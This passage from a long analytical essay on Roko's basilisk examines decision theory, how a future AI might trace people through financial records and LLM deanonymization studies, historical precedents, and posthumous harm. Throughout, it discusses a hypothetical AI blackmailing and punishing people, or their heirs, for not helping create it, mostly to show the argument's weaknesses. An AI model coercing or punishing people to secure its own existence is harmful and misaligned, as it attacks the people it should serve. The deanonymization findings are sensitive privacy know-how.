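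Yudkowsky also argued that the AI would rather bluff. It would do best if people believed in the punishment and helped, and it then saved the resources needed to punish anyone. To rule out a bluff, a person would need very strong evidence about how the AI makes decisions. Two AIs determined to cooperate might manage to give each other such evidence. But he asked why a human would make that effort only to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threat. He mentioned further obstacles but deliberately did not describe them, so nobody else can assess them.

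### Predicting a person and punishing a simulation

Discussions of the basilisk often bring in simulations at this point, but an AI might simulate a person either to predict what they would do or to have something to punish. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the predictor in Newcomb's problem could use a computer simulation, a mental picture of the player or some notes on scratch paper. With notes, it can correctly predict that someone will take one box without creating anything that could suffer.

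A prediction can be useful without being perfect or simulating a whole brain. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who makes the same choice as the player 90% of the time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Cooperating is then worth 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher average whenever the choices match more than 75% of the time.

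However, the argument needs the prediction to depend on the AI's decision, and a prediction can be accurate without doing so. Someone who assumes that every AI will ignore old donations may be right about nearly all AIs, but would make the same prediction about one that did repay donors. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar distinction using two calculators that both happen to be pink. Their colours match, but changing the colour of one would not change the other.

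In Roko's scenario, the earlier person has to predict the AI. The AI can look up what the person did, and it would need a model of the person only to work out why, in particular whether the choice depended on a prediction of what the AI would do. If the AI ran a detailed simulation to find out, it would have its answer when the simulation ended. Punishing the simulation would be a separate act that would take further resources, and the AI would need another reason to do it.

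### Refusing blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow FDT resist blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the victim is an AI that trades shares. A researcher who can predict the AI's behaviour perfectly has written a computer virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus will go off within a day unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

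Once the virus is released, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI would refuse to pay, the researcher would foresee that and not release it. Refusing works even though the virus, once released, would go off without any further decision from the researcher. The basilisk's threat is weaker, because the later AI would have to choose to carry it out.

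Refusing is less attractive when the blackmailer predicts badly. With the same figures, an agent that always refuses does better only if it receives such threats less than two-thirds as often as an agent that always pays. The later AI would gain nothing by threatening someone who always refuses, so it would leave that person alone if it chose its targets well. But a careless or vindictive AI might punish the person anyway.

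LessWrong's entry also describes a less absolute policy of Yudkowsky's. Two people have $10 to divide, and one demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing. The other thinks $5 is fair, so they accept the demand with a probability slightly below five in six. The person making the demand then gets a little under $5 on average, which is less than they would have got by asking for a fair share.

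One forum participant tried to defend Roko's argument against the point about refusal. He suggested that the AI only has to commit to punishing people before it finds out what they chose. Punishing those who refused would leave it worse off, but a reputation for punishing would lead others to give in, so it might gain on average. He doubted that a human could commit as firmly to refusing, though he accepted that someone who never followed the argument to its end would be safe from it.

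The timing makes less difference than this suggests. If people's choices did not depend on whether the AI would commit itself, it gains nothing by committing before it checks the records, and with the earlier numbers it still expects to lose 9. If their choices did depend on it, an AI that follows FDT would reward or punish them even after checking, just as the hitchhiker pays after reaching the city. The AI could also infer from its own existence that enough people had helped for someone to build it, so at most it could influence how soon that happened.

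### Why promises may be easier to keep than threats

A donor who hopes for a reward wants the promise to be reliable and may ask for a contract or a chance to inspect the design. Someone facing a threat would be better off if nobody could make it credible, and benefits from being known to refuse to give in. The evidence that a logical decision theory requires is therefore more likely to exist for a promise than for a threat.

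Threats and promises can also differ in how much the AI loses by carrying them out. When one person in ten helps, the AI has to punish nine people under a threat but reward only one under a promise. If it loses 10 units of value each time it punishes or rewards someone, its expected loss per person is 9 for the threat and 1 for the promise. The promise is then worthwhile if r is above 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the threat. The loss is smaller for threats when nearly everyone gives in, because the AI seldom has to punish anyone. Under Roko's rule, however, it would have to punish every potential donor who knew about the risks and kept back any disposable income, which would probably include almost all of them.

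It isn't always clear whether an AI is offering a reward or threatening a penalty. Suppose it gives everyone a comfortable income but pays former donors twice as much. People who did not donate might see this as a bonus for others or as a penalty for themselves. If they would have received the same income from an AI that paid no bonus, it is natural to call the extra money a reward. If the AI took the money for the bonus out of their share, it looks more like a penalty. A policy of accepting fair trades and refusing blackmail needs some way to decide such cases, and according to LessWrong's entry, nobody has yet formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail.

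## Finding and reaching living people through financial and other records

If the later AI has a motive to reward or punish people for what they did in 2010, it could use surviving records to look for those who are still alive. No one person seems to have come up with this reply to the time-travel objection.

An online essayist who worries that the basilisk might work imagines the AI searching for people at three levels. It might scan the internet for traces of people who thought about it and defied it. It might simulate roughly average human minds, using data about real people to make them realistic. Or it might simulate whole classes of people, and even aliens, who could come across the same argument. In all three cases, the essayist imagines the AI torturing simulations of whoever it finds. But scanning the internet can also turn up a name and an address, which would let the AI go to the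 actual person instead.

A future AI would have to obtain financial or other records, connect them to a particular person, and establish what that person did and knew. It would then have to deliver the reward or punishment.

### Who would still be alive

Someone who was 30 when Roko posted will be 52 in 2032 and 70 in 2050, the years two current forecasts give for the arrival of general AI. In late July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median date was 2050, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. The survey counted an AI as general only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Neither forecast is about an AI with the power to punish people, which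 might come later or never.

A reader of Roko's who was 30 in 2010 would be 52 in 2032 and 70 in 2050. At recent death rates in rich countries, more than nine in ten people aged 30 live to 52, and roughly eight in ten live to 70, so most of his younger readers would be alive at either date. A reader who was 60 in 2010 would be 82 in 2032 and 100 in 2050. People are also still learning about the idea, and someone who first reads about it at 20 in 2026 will be 44 in 2050.

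### Which records would survive

To apply Roko's rule exactly, an AI would need full details of each person's income and donations, because only complete accounts could prove that someone gave everything. It could show that someone fell short with much less, such as a single payment for a holiday in August 2010, which proves that the person kept some disposable income. To apply a gentler rule, such as a reward for anyone who gave at least $1,000, it would need only the record of the donation.

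Many of those records may be gone by 2032. Charities in England and Wales generally have to keep accounting records for six years, so a charity could have thrown out its record of a 2010 gift by 2017. American banks must keep most transaction records for five years. In the European Union, the five years start when the customer's relationship with the bank ends, so they may not have started for someone who still uses the same account. The US tax authority usually has three years to reassess a return, or six if the taxpayer left out a large share of their income, with no limit for fraud.

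Institutions often keep data for longer than they must, sometimes in forgotten backups. But the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it and lets people ask for its deletion. An organisation can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data, if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if deletion would seriously damage an archive kept in the public interest.

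Under these rules, evidence of what people paid probably lasts longer than evidence of what they knew. Banks must by law keep payment records for some years, while forums usually have no legal duty to keep a former member's comments. A payment also leaves several records, so deleting one does not delete the others. The donor's bank, the charity's bank and the charity each make one, and a donor who claims tax relief creates another.

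Records of cryptocurrency payments last longer. A public blockchain is a list of transactions that thousands of computers copy, and nobody can easily remove an old entry. It shows addresses, which are strings of characters, instead of names. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two fields, describes methods that use patterns in the blockchain to link addresses to each other and sometimes to real people. Other methods capture the internet address of a computer as it sends a transaction. An AI in 2050 could still study the old patterns, but it could use the internet addresses only if someone had recorded them at the time. Bitcoin was eighteen months old when Roko posted, so very few donations from 2010 would be on a blockchain.

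### From a record to a name

An AI with access to a bank's files could easily match names to payments, because the bank stores them together. Identifying people is harder when the AI has only data with the names removed, or posts written under pseudonyms. Researchers have been testing how well these measures protect people's identities.

De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers. Suppose someone knows that Scott paid at a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one person in the data paid at both on those days, that person is Scott, and the rest of his purchases in the data are also visible. The researchers found that four payments, each known only by shop and day, were enough to single out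 90% of people.

Making the data less precise gave people only limited protection. With shops grouped by the hundred, dates grouped into fifteen-day periods, and only rough prices, four payments were enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but ten were enough for more than 80%. *Unique in the shopping mall* also reports that people with high incomes were easier to single out than people with low ones, so the donors who could give the most may also be the easiest to find.

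Location data can be even more revealing. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined the movements of 100,000 people in Japan. One known place and time was enough to single out about 13% of them, and two were enough for about 97%.

In these studies, the searcher starts with facts about a known person and looks for that person's row in the data. The later AI might instead have to start with an unusual row and look for its owner, and a row can be unique without revealing whose it is. This distinction now matters in Europe, where the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with competitors. According to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), the European Commission holds that isolating all of one user's records counts as re-identification only once someone reliably links them to a particular individual. *Anonymous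 in Name Only* (2026) gives the distinction less weight in this case because Google's data covers nearly everyone in the region. A record that is unique in the data is therefore probably unique in the population, and an identifying detail in it is likely to lead to its owner.

Finding the owner used to take a skilled investigator many hours, and language models have greatly reduced that work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used two well-known releases of supposedly anonymous data, one of which contained Netflix film ratings. They gave a model a few of one user's ratings, with some of the scores and dates altered, and asked it to find that user among 1,000 anonymous histories. Given two ratings, GPT-5 chose the right history 79% of the time. An older method designed for this task was right 56% to 60% of the time, and Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the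 time. Given eight ratings, all three were right at least 97% of the time.

Identifying people from the other release is closer to what the later AI would have to do. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' search histories without their names. Ko and colleagues discarded histories in which people had plainly identified themselves, then picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. From these histories, a Gemini model that did not exist in 2006 and had access to the web named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. However, the researchers chose the 40 histories because they looked promising, so the result does not show what share of AOL's users a model could identify.

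*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. All had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A million profiles would therefore cost $1 million to $4 million, which many governments and companies could afford today.

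The same team split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and tried to match the two parts among 10,000 candidates. The method correctly matched about a third of the users, and 99% of the matches it made were right. People's interests and habits evidently stay recognisable for a year, though matching them across forty years would be much harder. Lermen and colleagues warn that their results may overstate real-world success, since people who publicly link their accounts probably reveal more than people who want to stay anonymous.

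People can be much easier to identify when there is information about them online. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used a language model to write 822 artificial interviews based on facts about real Reddit users who had posted links to pages about themselves. The best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Names given with high confidence by the six strongest model set-ups were correct 89% to 97% of the time. In 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or about 3%. Some of the other interviewees may be identifiable too, but a search has little to find when someone has no website, publications or public profile.

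Removing names from data may protect people less as time passes. Wen and Li cite a 2009 argument by the legal scholar Paul Ohm that data that seems anonymous when released can become identifiable as outside information accumulates. An AI in 2050 would have more of that information and presumably better methods, but it could not identify anyone from a record that no longer existed.

### Proving what someone knew

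Knowing about a possible future AI and doing nothing about it creates no payment record, so evidence that someone knew would have to come from other records, such as a comment on LessWrong, an email to a friend or a search for "Roko's basilisk".

Evidence that someone knew about the basilisk varies in strength. Someone who argued with Roko in the comments clearly knew about it. A server log shows only that a device loaded a page, and its owner may have closed the page after reading the title. Someone who heard about the basilisk in conversation may have left no evidence. The date also matters, because a person who first heard of the basilisk in 2014 could not have ignored it in 2010.

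A missing donation record does not prove that someone gave nothing. The person might have given cash, donated anonymously or used a spouse's account, or the charity might have closed without preserving its files. Roko's rule counted only money, but in many retellings the AI judges people by whether they helped, which they could also do by working unpaid or taking a lower salary. An employer's records might show the salary but would not show what the person could have earned elsewhere.

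Lost records also weaken the incentive the threat is meant to create. Suppose the AI identifies 90% of the people who knew and punishes each of them unless it finds a record of a donation. If only one donation record in five survives, a donor still has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of punishment, compared with 90% for someone who gave nothing. Donating reduces the risk by only 18 percentage points. A donor who kept a receipt could reduce it further if the AI accepted the receipt.

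### How many of the accused would be innocent

Even a fairly accurate search can flag mostly the wrong people if the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000, or 1%, knew about the future AI and did not help. If the AI's method flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag 90 of the 100 and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 people flagged, or about 15%, knew and did not help.

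Lermen and colleagues derive a formula for the same problem in matching online accounts:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Precision is the share of the method's answers that are correct, and π is the share of people who have a match in the data. Among people with a match, T is the share the method matches correctly and M is the share it matches to someone else. Among people without a match, F is the share for whom the method names someone anyway. With π = 0.01, T = 0.9, M = 0 and F = 0.05, precision is 15%, as in the example.

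To be right about nine in ten of the people it flags, the AI would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% while still detecting 90% of the people it wants. Normally, a stricter standard of proof means missing more people. In one of the Reddit tests, the researchers calculated that if only one user in 10,000 had a match to find, their method could keep 90% of its answers correct but would find only about 9% of the users who had a match. An equally careful AI could punish a few people with some confidence, but it would miss most of the people it was looking for.

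An AI that cared about human welfare would have an obvious reason to avoid mistakes. So would one that cared only about the incentive, because a threat works by making refusal riskier than helping, and punishing people who helped reduces that difference in risk. LessWrong's entry quotes Roko admitting that the punishment "would be unjust", and he was writing about people who fit his rule. With the numbers above, the AI would flag more than five people who did not fit the rule for every one who did.

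People are easier to find when the AI offers a reward, because it can announce the reward and let them come forward with proof. Former donors have a reason to keep receipts and to supply any records the charity has lost. Some people would make false claims, but the AI could check each claim against a specific payment, which is much simpler than searching a whole population for people who knew something and did nothing. People who expect punishment may delete their accounts or stay silent about what they knew.

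### Reaching the person

A bank record from 2010 gives the customer's address in 2010. By 2050 the person may have moved several times, changed their name and closed the account. Governments deal with this by giving people a tax or identity number that stays the same, and an AI with access to those systems could follow someone from one address to the next. Without that access, it would have to find the person some other way.

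An AI that worked for a government or a bank might pay the people it found a bonus, change their tax bills or refuse them loans. Punishing people legally would be harder than rewarding them, since most legal systems forbid criminal penalties for acts that were lawful at the time, while giving money away rarely requires special permission. An AI that ignored the law would need power that records alone do not provide, such as control of payment systems or of machines that could physically act on people.

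On a blockchain, the AI could reward someone without knowing who or where they were. Anyone can send money to an old address, and whoever still has its secret key can spend it. Taking money out generally requires the key, so punishing someone by taking their money is harder. Many early users have lost their keys and could not spend a reward sent to their old addresses.

### A reward for earlier users

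Uniswap is a service for trading cryptocurrencies that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. In September 2020 it created a token called UNI, which lets holders vote on how the service develops. It offered 400 UNI to each of the 251,534 addresses that had used the service before 1 September, including about 12,000 that had only attempted transactions that failed. The Defiant's *Uniswap's UNI Instantly Becomes One of DeFi's Most Widely Held Tokens* valued 400 UNI at around $1,200, so the whole offer to past users was worth about $300 million.

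The records also allowed finer distinctions. A further 49,192 addresses had deposited funds for others to trade with. Uniswap calculated their share second by second from its launch, giving more weight to deposits from times when few others were contributing. An AI that wanted to favour its earliest supporters could use a similar formula. Uniswap also rewarded people for attempting transactions that failed.

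People could claim the grant without giving their names. According to Uniswap's instructions, users connected the digital wallet that controlled their address, clicked a button and approved the transaction. DeFi Rate's *Uniswap Launches UNI Governance Token With Community Airdrop* says that people who had used several wallets could claim several times. To treat each person equally, Uniswap would have had to find out which addresses had the same owner.

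crypto.news' *Uniswap Announces UNI Tokens, Airdrops Over $1,200 to Users* describes the launch as a surprise, so most people had probably used the service for other reasons. Uniswap also had something to gain in 2020. A rival called SushiSwap was using its own token to attract Uniswap's users, and CoinDesk reports that Andre Cronje, the developer of another project, saw the grant as a defensive response. This is the kind of reason that even an agent following causal decision theory can have, since rewarding past users might keep them from leaving. An analysis published on the blockchain-data site Dune two years later concluded that the grant had not lived up to its promise, although it had become a model for others.

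Uniswap's reward also led traders to start using new services that had no token yet, in the hope that these would one day reward early users too. This practice, known as airdrop farming, shows that people will act on the prospect of a reward that nobody has promised. But these traders had recent examples and were using services that already existed, while a donor in 2010 had no example of an AI that repaid its supporters. Uniswap also had a complete public ledger and rewarded people less than two years after they used it. It did not have to establish what anyone knew, and it did not punish people who had stayed away.

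### The Nazi Party's membership cards

The clearest precedent for penalties comes from Germany after the Second World War. In April 1945, trucks took the Nazi Party's membership cards from its Munich headquarters to a paper mill for pulping. The mill's manager, Hanns Huber, soon stopped the work, hid the remaining cards under wastepaper and told the Americans about them. Staas (2026) writes in *Nazi Party Membership Registry*, an article for the newspaper DIE ZEIT, that the Allies' effort to remove Nazis from public life would have been impossible without these files. The Allies gave Germans a questionnaire whose first question after the personal details was whether they had ever belonged to the party, and the cards let the Allies check the answers. According to DW, Germany's international broadcaster, the US military stored the cards in Berlin with other documents needed to prepare the Nuremberg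 trials.

The occupation authorities did not yet exist when most of these people joined the party, but they used old records to identify living members and removed many of them from their jobs. This required no simulation, and the penalties did not depend on members having foreseen them.

The party's files also show that duplicate records can make up for each other's losses. About 10.2 million Germans joined between 1925 and 1945, and the party kept two sets of membership cards, one in alphabetical order and one by region. About 4.5 million cards survive from the alphabetical set and 8.2 million from the regional one. The researcher Jürgen Falter estimates that together they cover some 90% of members. Similarly, if both a bank and a charity record a donation, one record may survive when the other is lost.

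A card records a member's name, date and place of birth, residence, occupation and date of joining, but not why the person joined. Staas notes that those who joined before 1933 were believers, while many later members were opportunists, and that some perpetrators never joined. Joining required a signed application, so the cards are good evidence against people who later claimed that someone had enrolled them without their knowledge. But the party had no reason to keep a card for every German who knew what it was doing and did not resist. An AI looking for people who knew and did nothing would have the same gap in its records.

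Good records did not guarantee lasting penalties either. After 1949, most of the people the Allies had removed were able to continue their careers, some at the highest levels of the state. The Americans still kept the cards in Berlin, but the West German government had little wish to pursue former members. In the early 1950s, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer called for an end to "this sniffing out of Nazis".

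The files have since become far easier to search. *One Name at a Time*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), explains that people used to have to file a formal request with Germany's Federal Archives or spend a long time searching microfilm in the United States. The US National Archives began putting its copies online in late 2025. DIE ZEIT downloaded them, used AI to make the cards legible, and in April 2026 opened a search by name that takes seconds. Thousands of readers wrote to the newspaper or shared the page, many after finding a father or grandfather. The youngest members were born in the late 1920s, so almost everyone named on the cards had died by the time the search opened.

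## If the person has died

Readers who found a dead grandfather in the Nazi Party's membership cards could think less of him, but they could no longer hold him accountable for joining. Similarly, a later AI that traced a dead donor, or a dead person who had refused to donate, could act only on that person's property, relatives, reputation and physical remains, unless it could make a copy of the person.

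Death can make some of the search easier. In England and Wales, anyone can order a copy of a will after probate, and a will usually names the heirs. The European Union's data protection regulation no longer restricts what organisations keep about a person after they die, although some member states have their own rules.

### Property, heirs, reputation and remains

Suppose someone dies in 2030 and leaves a house and some savings. The executors pay the debts and pass on the rest, usually within a year or two, so an AI confiscating the estate in 2050 would have to take it from the heirs. Copyright in the United States and the European Union generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so if the person was a writer, the AI could increase or cut off their royalties until 2100, but the heirs would gain or lose that money too.

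The AI could also reward or punish the heirs directly, by paying the university fees of a donor's granddaughter or refusing a loan to the son of someone who gave nothing. In 2018, the record label 4AD joked about this in a press release for "We Appreciate Power", a song by the Canadian musician Grimes. According to Business Insider, the release promised that future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported their message "and be less likely to delete your offspring".

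The AI would need little more than the records to change a dead person's reputation. It could publish a list of donors, or of people who knew about the risks and gave nothing. Governments sometimes revise the official standing of dead people. A British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency in 1952 for a relationship with another man, and he died two years later. Queen Elizabeth II pardoned him in December 2013, and a 2017 law pardoned thousands of other dead men for similar offences.

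Governments have also punished the dead. Oliver Cromwell, who ruled as Lord Protector after the execution of King Charles I, died in 1658. After the monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament used the king's death warrant, which Cromwell had signed, to identify the people responsible. It declared Cromwell guilty of treason and confiscated his property. On 30 January 1661, twelve years to the day after the king's execution, the authorities hanged and beheaded Cromwell's corpse. His head stayed on a pole above Westminster Hall until at least 1684.

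Neither man could know what later governments did. Philosophers disagree about whether it could still have been good or bad for them.

### The Epicurean argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. His reasoning applies at least as well to anything that happens after death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument from two main assumptions: that only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves, and that anything else is good or bad for them only through the experiences it gives them. On these assumptions, an event that happens after someone has ceased to exist cannot be good or bad for them, because it gives them no experiences.

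The usual explanation of why death is bad does not show that an AI could harm someone who is already dead. Thomas Nagel and other philosophers argue that death can be bad for someone because it deprives them of good years they would otherwise have had. But if a person dies in 2040 and an AI slanders them in 2050, the slander deprives them of nothing they could have enjoyed.

*Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) separates two requirements that can make harm to the dead seem impossible. One is that an event can be bad for a person only if it affects their experience. Nagel challenged this with the case of a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are polite to his face. He never finds out or suffers from it, yet many people think his life is going worse than he believes.

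The other requirement is that a person must exist when they are badly off. Nagel's betrayed man meets it because he is alive while his friends mock him. Anyone who believes in posthumous harm has to explain who is harmed and when, since a dead person no longer exists.

### Pitcher and Feinberg

In 1984 the philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg both argued that when someone is harmed after death, the harm is to the person who was once alive. Hauskeller (2017) explains that Pitcher distinguished this "ante-mortem person" from the dead "post-mortem person" and held that events after death can harm only the ante-mortem person.

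Suppose that from 1995, when she was fifteen, Helen wanted people always to think of her as honest. She refused to donate in 2010 and died in 2040. In 2050 the AI spreads a false story that she was a thief, and everyone believes it. On Pitcher's view, the story makes it true that Helen's reputation was going to be ruined. She was therefore worse off for as long as she wanted the opposite, from 1995 until she died, although she never knew it. Feinberg likewise dated the harm from when a person acquires the interest that later events defeat.

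Feinberg had previously held that a person's interests outlive them, and that later events harm the interests themselves. He gave this up in 1984 because it treated each interest as if it were a little person. Christopher Frugé once suggested instead that people continue after death as abstract objects, but as Heathwood points out, it is hard to see how something that is not conscious could be well or badly off. Pitcher and Feinberg's view avoids this problem because Helen certainly existed in 2010.

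### Does the harm work backwards?

The obvious objection is that this is backward causation, because a lie the AI tells in 2050 would have to harm the person in 2010. Ernest Partridge, an early critic of Feinberg, wrote in 1981 that no event after a person's death can alter any moment of their life.

Defenders reply that no earlier event changes. Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, compares a change in a dead person's reputation to a wife's becoming a widow. If a man dies in Norway while his wife is asleep in Peru, she becomes a widow at that moment, without any signal reaching her or any change in her body or mind. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change, which is a change in a thing's relations to other things but not in the thing itself. Scarre adds that the dead can undergo such changes too. When the cardinals elected a successor to John Paul II in 2005, John Paul I,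 who had died in 1978, went from being the second most recent pope to the third.

The comparison answers part of the objection by showing that a fact about someone can depend on an event that has no physical effect on them. But the wife becomes a widow only when her husband dies, whereas Pitcher and Feinberg's view requires an event in 2050 to determine a fact about Helen in 2010.

Heathwood, defending Pitcher, uses another example that fills this gap. Mia smokes a cigarette today and says it is her last. If she smokes again in five years, then today's cigarette was not her last. Her lapse determines only whether she described the cigarette correctly, and has no effect on how it burned. Similarly, the AI's lie in 2050 does not change Helen's thoughts, feelings or bank balance in 2010. It determines only whether her wish for a lasting good name would come true. Luper, in *Retroactive Harms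 and Wrongs*, accepts that no event causally affects an earlier time, but still holds that some events after a person's death harm them while they are alive.

James Stacey Taylor, who rejects posthumous harm, accepts that later events can make earlier descriptions true or false. He argues that its defenders still have to show that harm can work this way. Later events can make someone the last pope but two, but that isn't bad for him, and a description that later becomes true of Helen need not be bad for her either. Heathwood replies that the lie makes it true that Helen had a desire in 2010 that was going to be frustrated, and that having such a desire is bad for the person who has it. Neither step involves a cause that comes after its effect.

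This answers the charge of backward causation well. But its second step counts a frustrated desire as harmful even though Helen never felt the frustration, and Epicureans deny that. Walter Glannon, another critic, holds that harm requires a real change for the worse in a person's body or mind. The disagreement is therefore about what makes a life go badly, so facts about time or causation can't settle it.

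In 1987, Joan Callahan raised a different problem about timing. If a negligent undertaker harms a dead man by burying him against his wishes, and the harm occurs during the man's life, the undertaker seems to be to blame before doing anything wrong. In Helen's case, the AI would be to blame in 2010, before it existed. Raymond Belliotti replies that blame can begin with the act even if the harm came earlier. That seems right, since we can blame the AI only for something it has done.

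### Desires that nobody has any more

In his book *Dead Wrong* (2019), David Boonin argues that posthumous harm is possible. According to Timmerman's review, Boonin starts from the claim that one person can harm another without the victim feeling it, as in Nagel's example. If so, he argues, frustrating someone's desires is a way of harming them. Desires about what happens after death can be frustrated too, so an act after someone's death can harm them. Taylor rejects the first claim because he thinks only experiences can make a life better or worse.

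A person could accept Boonin's first claim and still doubt the conclusion. The betrayed man still wants loyal friends while his friends are mocking him, but by 2050 Helen no longer wants anything. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. By fifty he has lost interest, and few people would say he is worse off for missing the ride.

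Derek Parfit's answer was that only some desires are conditional on our still having them. The boy presumably wants the ride only if he still wants it at fifty, whereas Helen's wish about her name was never meant to lapse when she died. Heathwood is not fully satisfied with this, because even if the boy had insisted at six that he wanted the ride whether or not he later changed his mind, he still seems to lose nothing by missing it at fifty. It might matter that the boy changed his mind while Helen merely died, but we would probably also ignore his earlier desire if he had lost it through a blow to the head.

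Scarre defends Pitcher and Feinberg, but he also describes a case that is awkward for their view. An invented painter called Vin Gough longs for critics to admire his work but dies poor and miserable without winning them over. Later generations pay millions for his pictures. It sounds strained to say that his life was therefore better than it seemed. Yet if King Priam of Troy had died happy just before the Greeks arrived to destroy his city, many people would still think that the disaster counted against his life. Scarre explains the difference by saying that well-being has several parts, and that we focus on whether Priam's life's work lasted but on how unhappy the painter was.

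If Scarre is right, a posthumous reward could do little for someone whose life was miserable, but it might do more for someone who mainly cared about a project. Someone who donated in 2010 because they wanted a beneficial AI to exist would get their main wish once the AI existed. It would not have to do anything else for them, and a statue might add nothing if they had never wanted one.

The AI would also need to know what a dead person had wanted. Turing's pardon benefited him, on a desire-based view, only if he had wanted official forgiveness or something close to it. Someone who never cared what people would say after their death would have no such desire for the AI to frustrate. (Barbara Baum Levenbook holds instead that degradation is bad for people whether or not they mind it, and that abusing a corpse can degrade the person whose body it was. On that view, the authorities might have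 harmed Cromwell even if he had been indifferent to what became of his body.)

Even people who believe in posthumous harm may think it is small. Aristotle allowed that honours and dishonours after death might affect a person, but much less than similar events during life. Scarre suggests that the fall of Troy would have been less bad for Priam if it had come a century after his death, because he probably cared less about a future that distant. Slander by an AI in 2110 would be far milder than the "living hell" of Roko's post.

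### Harm, punishment and incentive

Harming a dead person, if it is possible, would not by itself punish them. An AI might frustrate a dead man's wishes by clearing his family's graveyard to build a data centre, without knowing who he was. To punish him, it would have to act against him because of something he had done. He would deserve the punishment only if he had done wrong, and keeping some of one's income in 2010 is not obviously wrong. A dead person also cannot hear the accusation, answer it or make amends.

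Pitcher and Feinberg's view of when posthumous harm occurs makes posthumous punishment even stranger. Helen had wanted a good name since 1995, and she refused to donate in 2010. If the AI ruined her name as a punishment, the harm would date from 1995, so she would have been harmed for fifteen years before she committed the offence. This doesn't make their view contradictory, but the harm looks very unlike an ordinary penalty.

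Roko's argument, however, depends on people changing what they do while they are alive, not on whether the dead can be harmed or deserve punishment. Suppose Tom was 60 in 2010 and expected to die before any powerful AI existed. If he believed that such an AI would make life hard for the children of people who had refused to donate, he had a reason to donate, because he loved his daughter and she might still be alive then. He would have had this reason even if Epicurus was right that nothing could harm him after his death, and even if he had done nothing that deserved punishment.

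Concern for reputation can work in the same way. If Tom dreads people despising him after his death, he may donate to prevent it. An Epicurean would call this dread a mistake, but it can still move him to act. The dread is also unpleasant while he is alive, so it can harm him even on Epicurus's assumptions. Someone who had no close relatives and did not care about their reputation would have neither reason to donate.

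Partridge, Callahan and Taylor, who reject posthumous harm, explain wills along these lines. Living people want to be able to provide for their families after they die, and a society that reliably carries out wills assures them that they can. This gives the society a reason to carry out wills even if breaking one doesn't harm the dead person. English law once used people's concern about what happens after their death as a threat. From 1752, judges could order that a murderer's body hang in chains beside a public road after the execution, to deter living people who could imagine the same happening to them.

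### Penalising the heirs

Like a kidnapper's threat, a threat against Tom's daughter might influence Tom because he loves her, but carrying it out would be unjust to her. She may have been a child in 2010, or not yet born. She could not have made her father donate, and she may have given generously herself. Calling the penalty Tom's punishment does not make it fairer, because she would suffer all of it, while at most one of Tom's wishes would go unfulfilled.

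Under the old English law of treason, a conviction could bring "corruption of blood", which prevented descendants from inheriting through the traitor. The United States Constitution, drafted in 1787, forbids corruption of blood for treason and limits the forfeiture of a traitor's property to the traitor's lifetime.

The money that Helen kept in 2010 was lawfully hers and nobody else had a claim to it, so taking it from her son would not return anything to anyone. A defender of the penalty might say that heirs lose only a windfall they did nothing to earn. That is a good argument when the property was stolen. If Helen had stolen a painting, her son should give it back to its owner.

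The longer the AI waited, the less sense the penalty would make. Someone born in 2070 has eight great-grandparents, and one of them might have donated in 2010 while the other seven did not. The AI would have to decide whether to reward this person or punish them.

Rewarding heirs is easier to defend. If the AI paid from its own resources for a donor's granddaughter to go to university, it would not have to take anything from anyone else. Her classmates might still reasonably object that a place at university should not depend on a grandmother's donation in 2010.

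## What it would take to rebuild a person's mind

Paying a granddaughter's university fees rewards her, not the dead donor. If the later AI wanted the donor to experience the reward, it would need to produce a mind that could experience something. Discussions of the basilisk usually call this "simulating" the person, but the word covers four different things. The AI could use someone's records to imitate how they behaved. If their brain had been preserved, it could emulate the brain. It could make a statistical guess at a mind that fits the records. Or it could run an enormous number of possible minds and hope that one of them was right. (Whether even a perfect result would be the person who acted is a separate question.)

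### Imitating someone from their records

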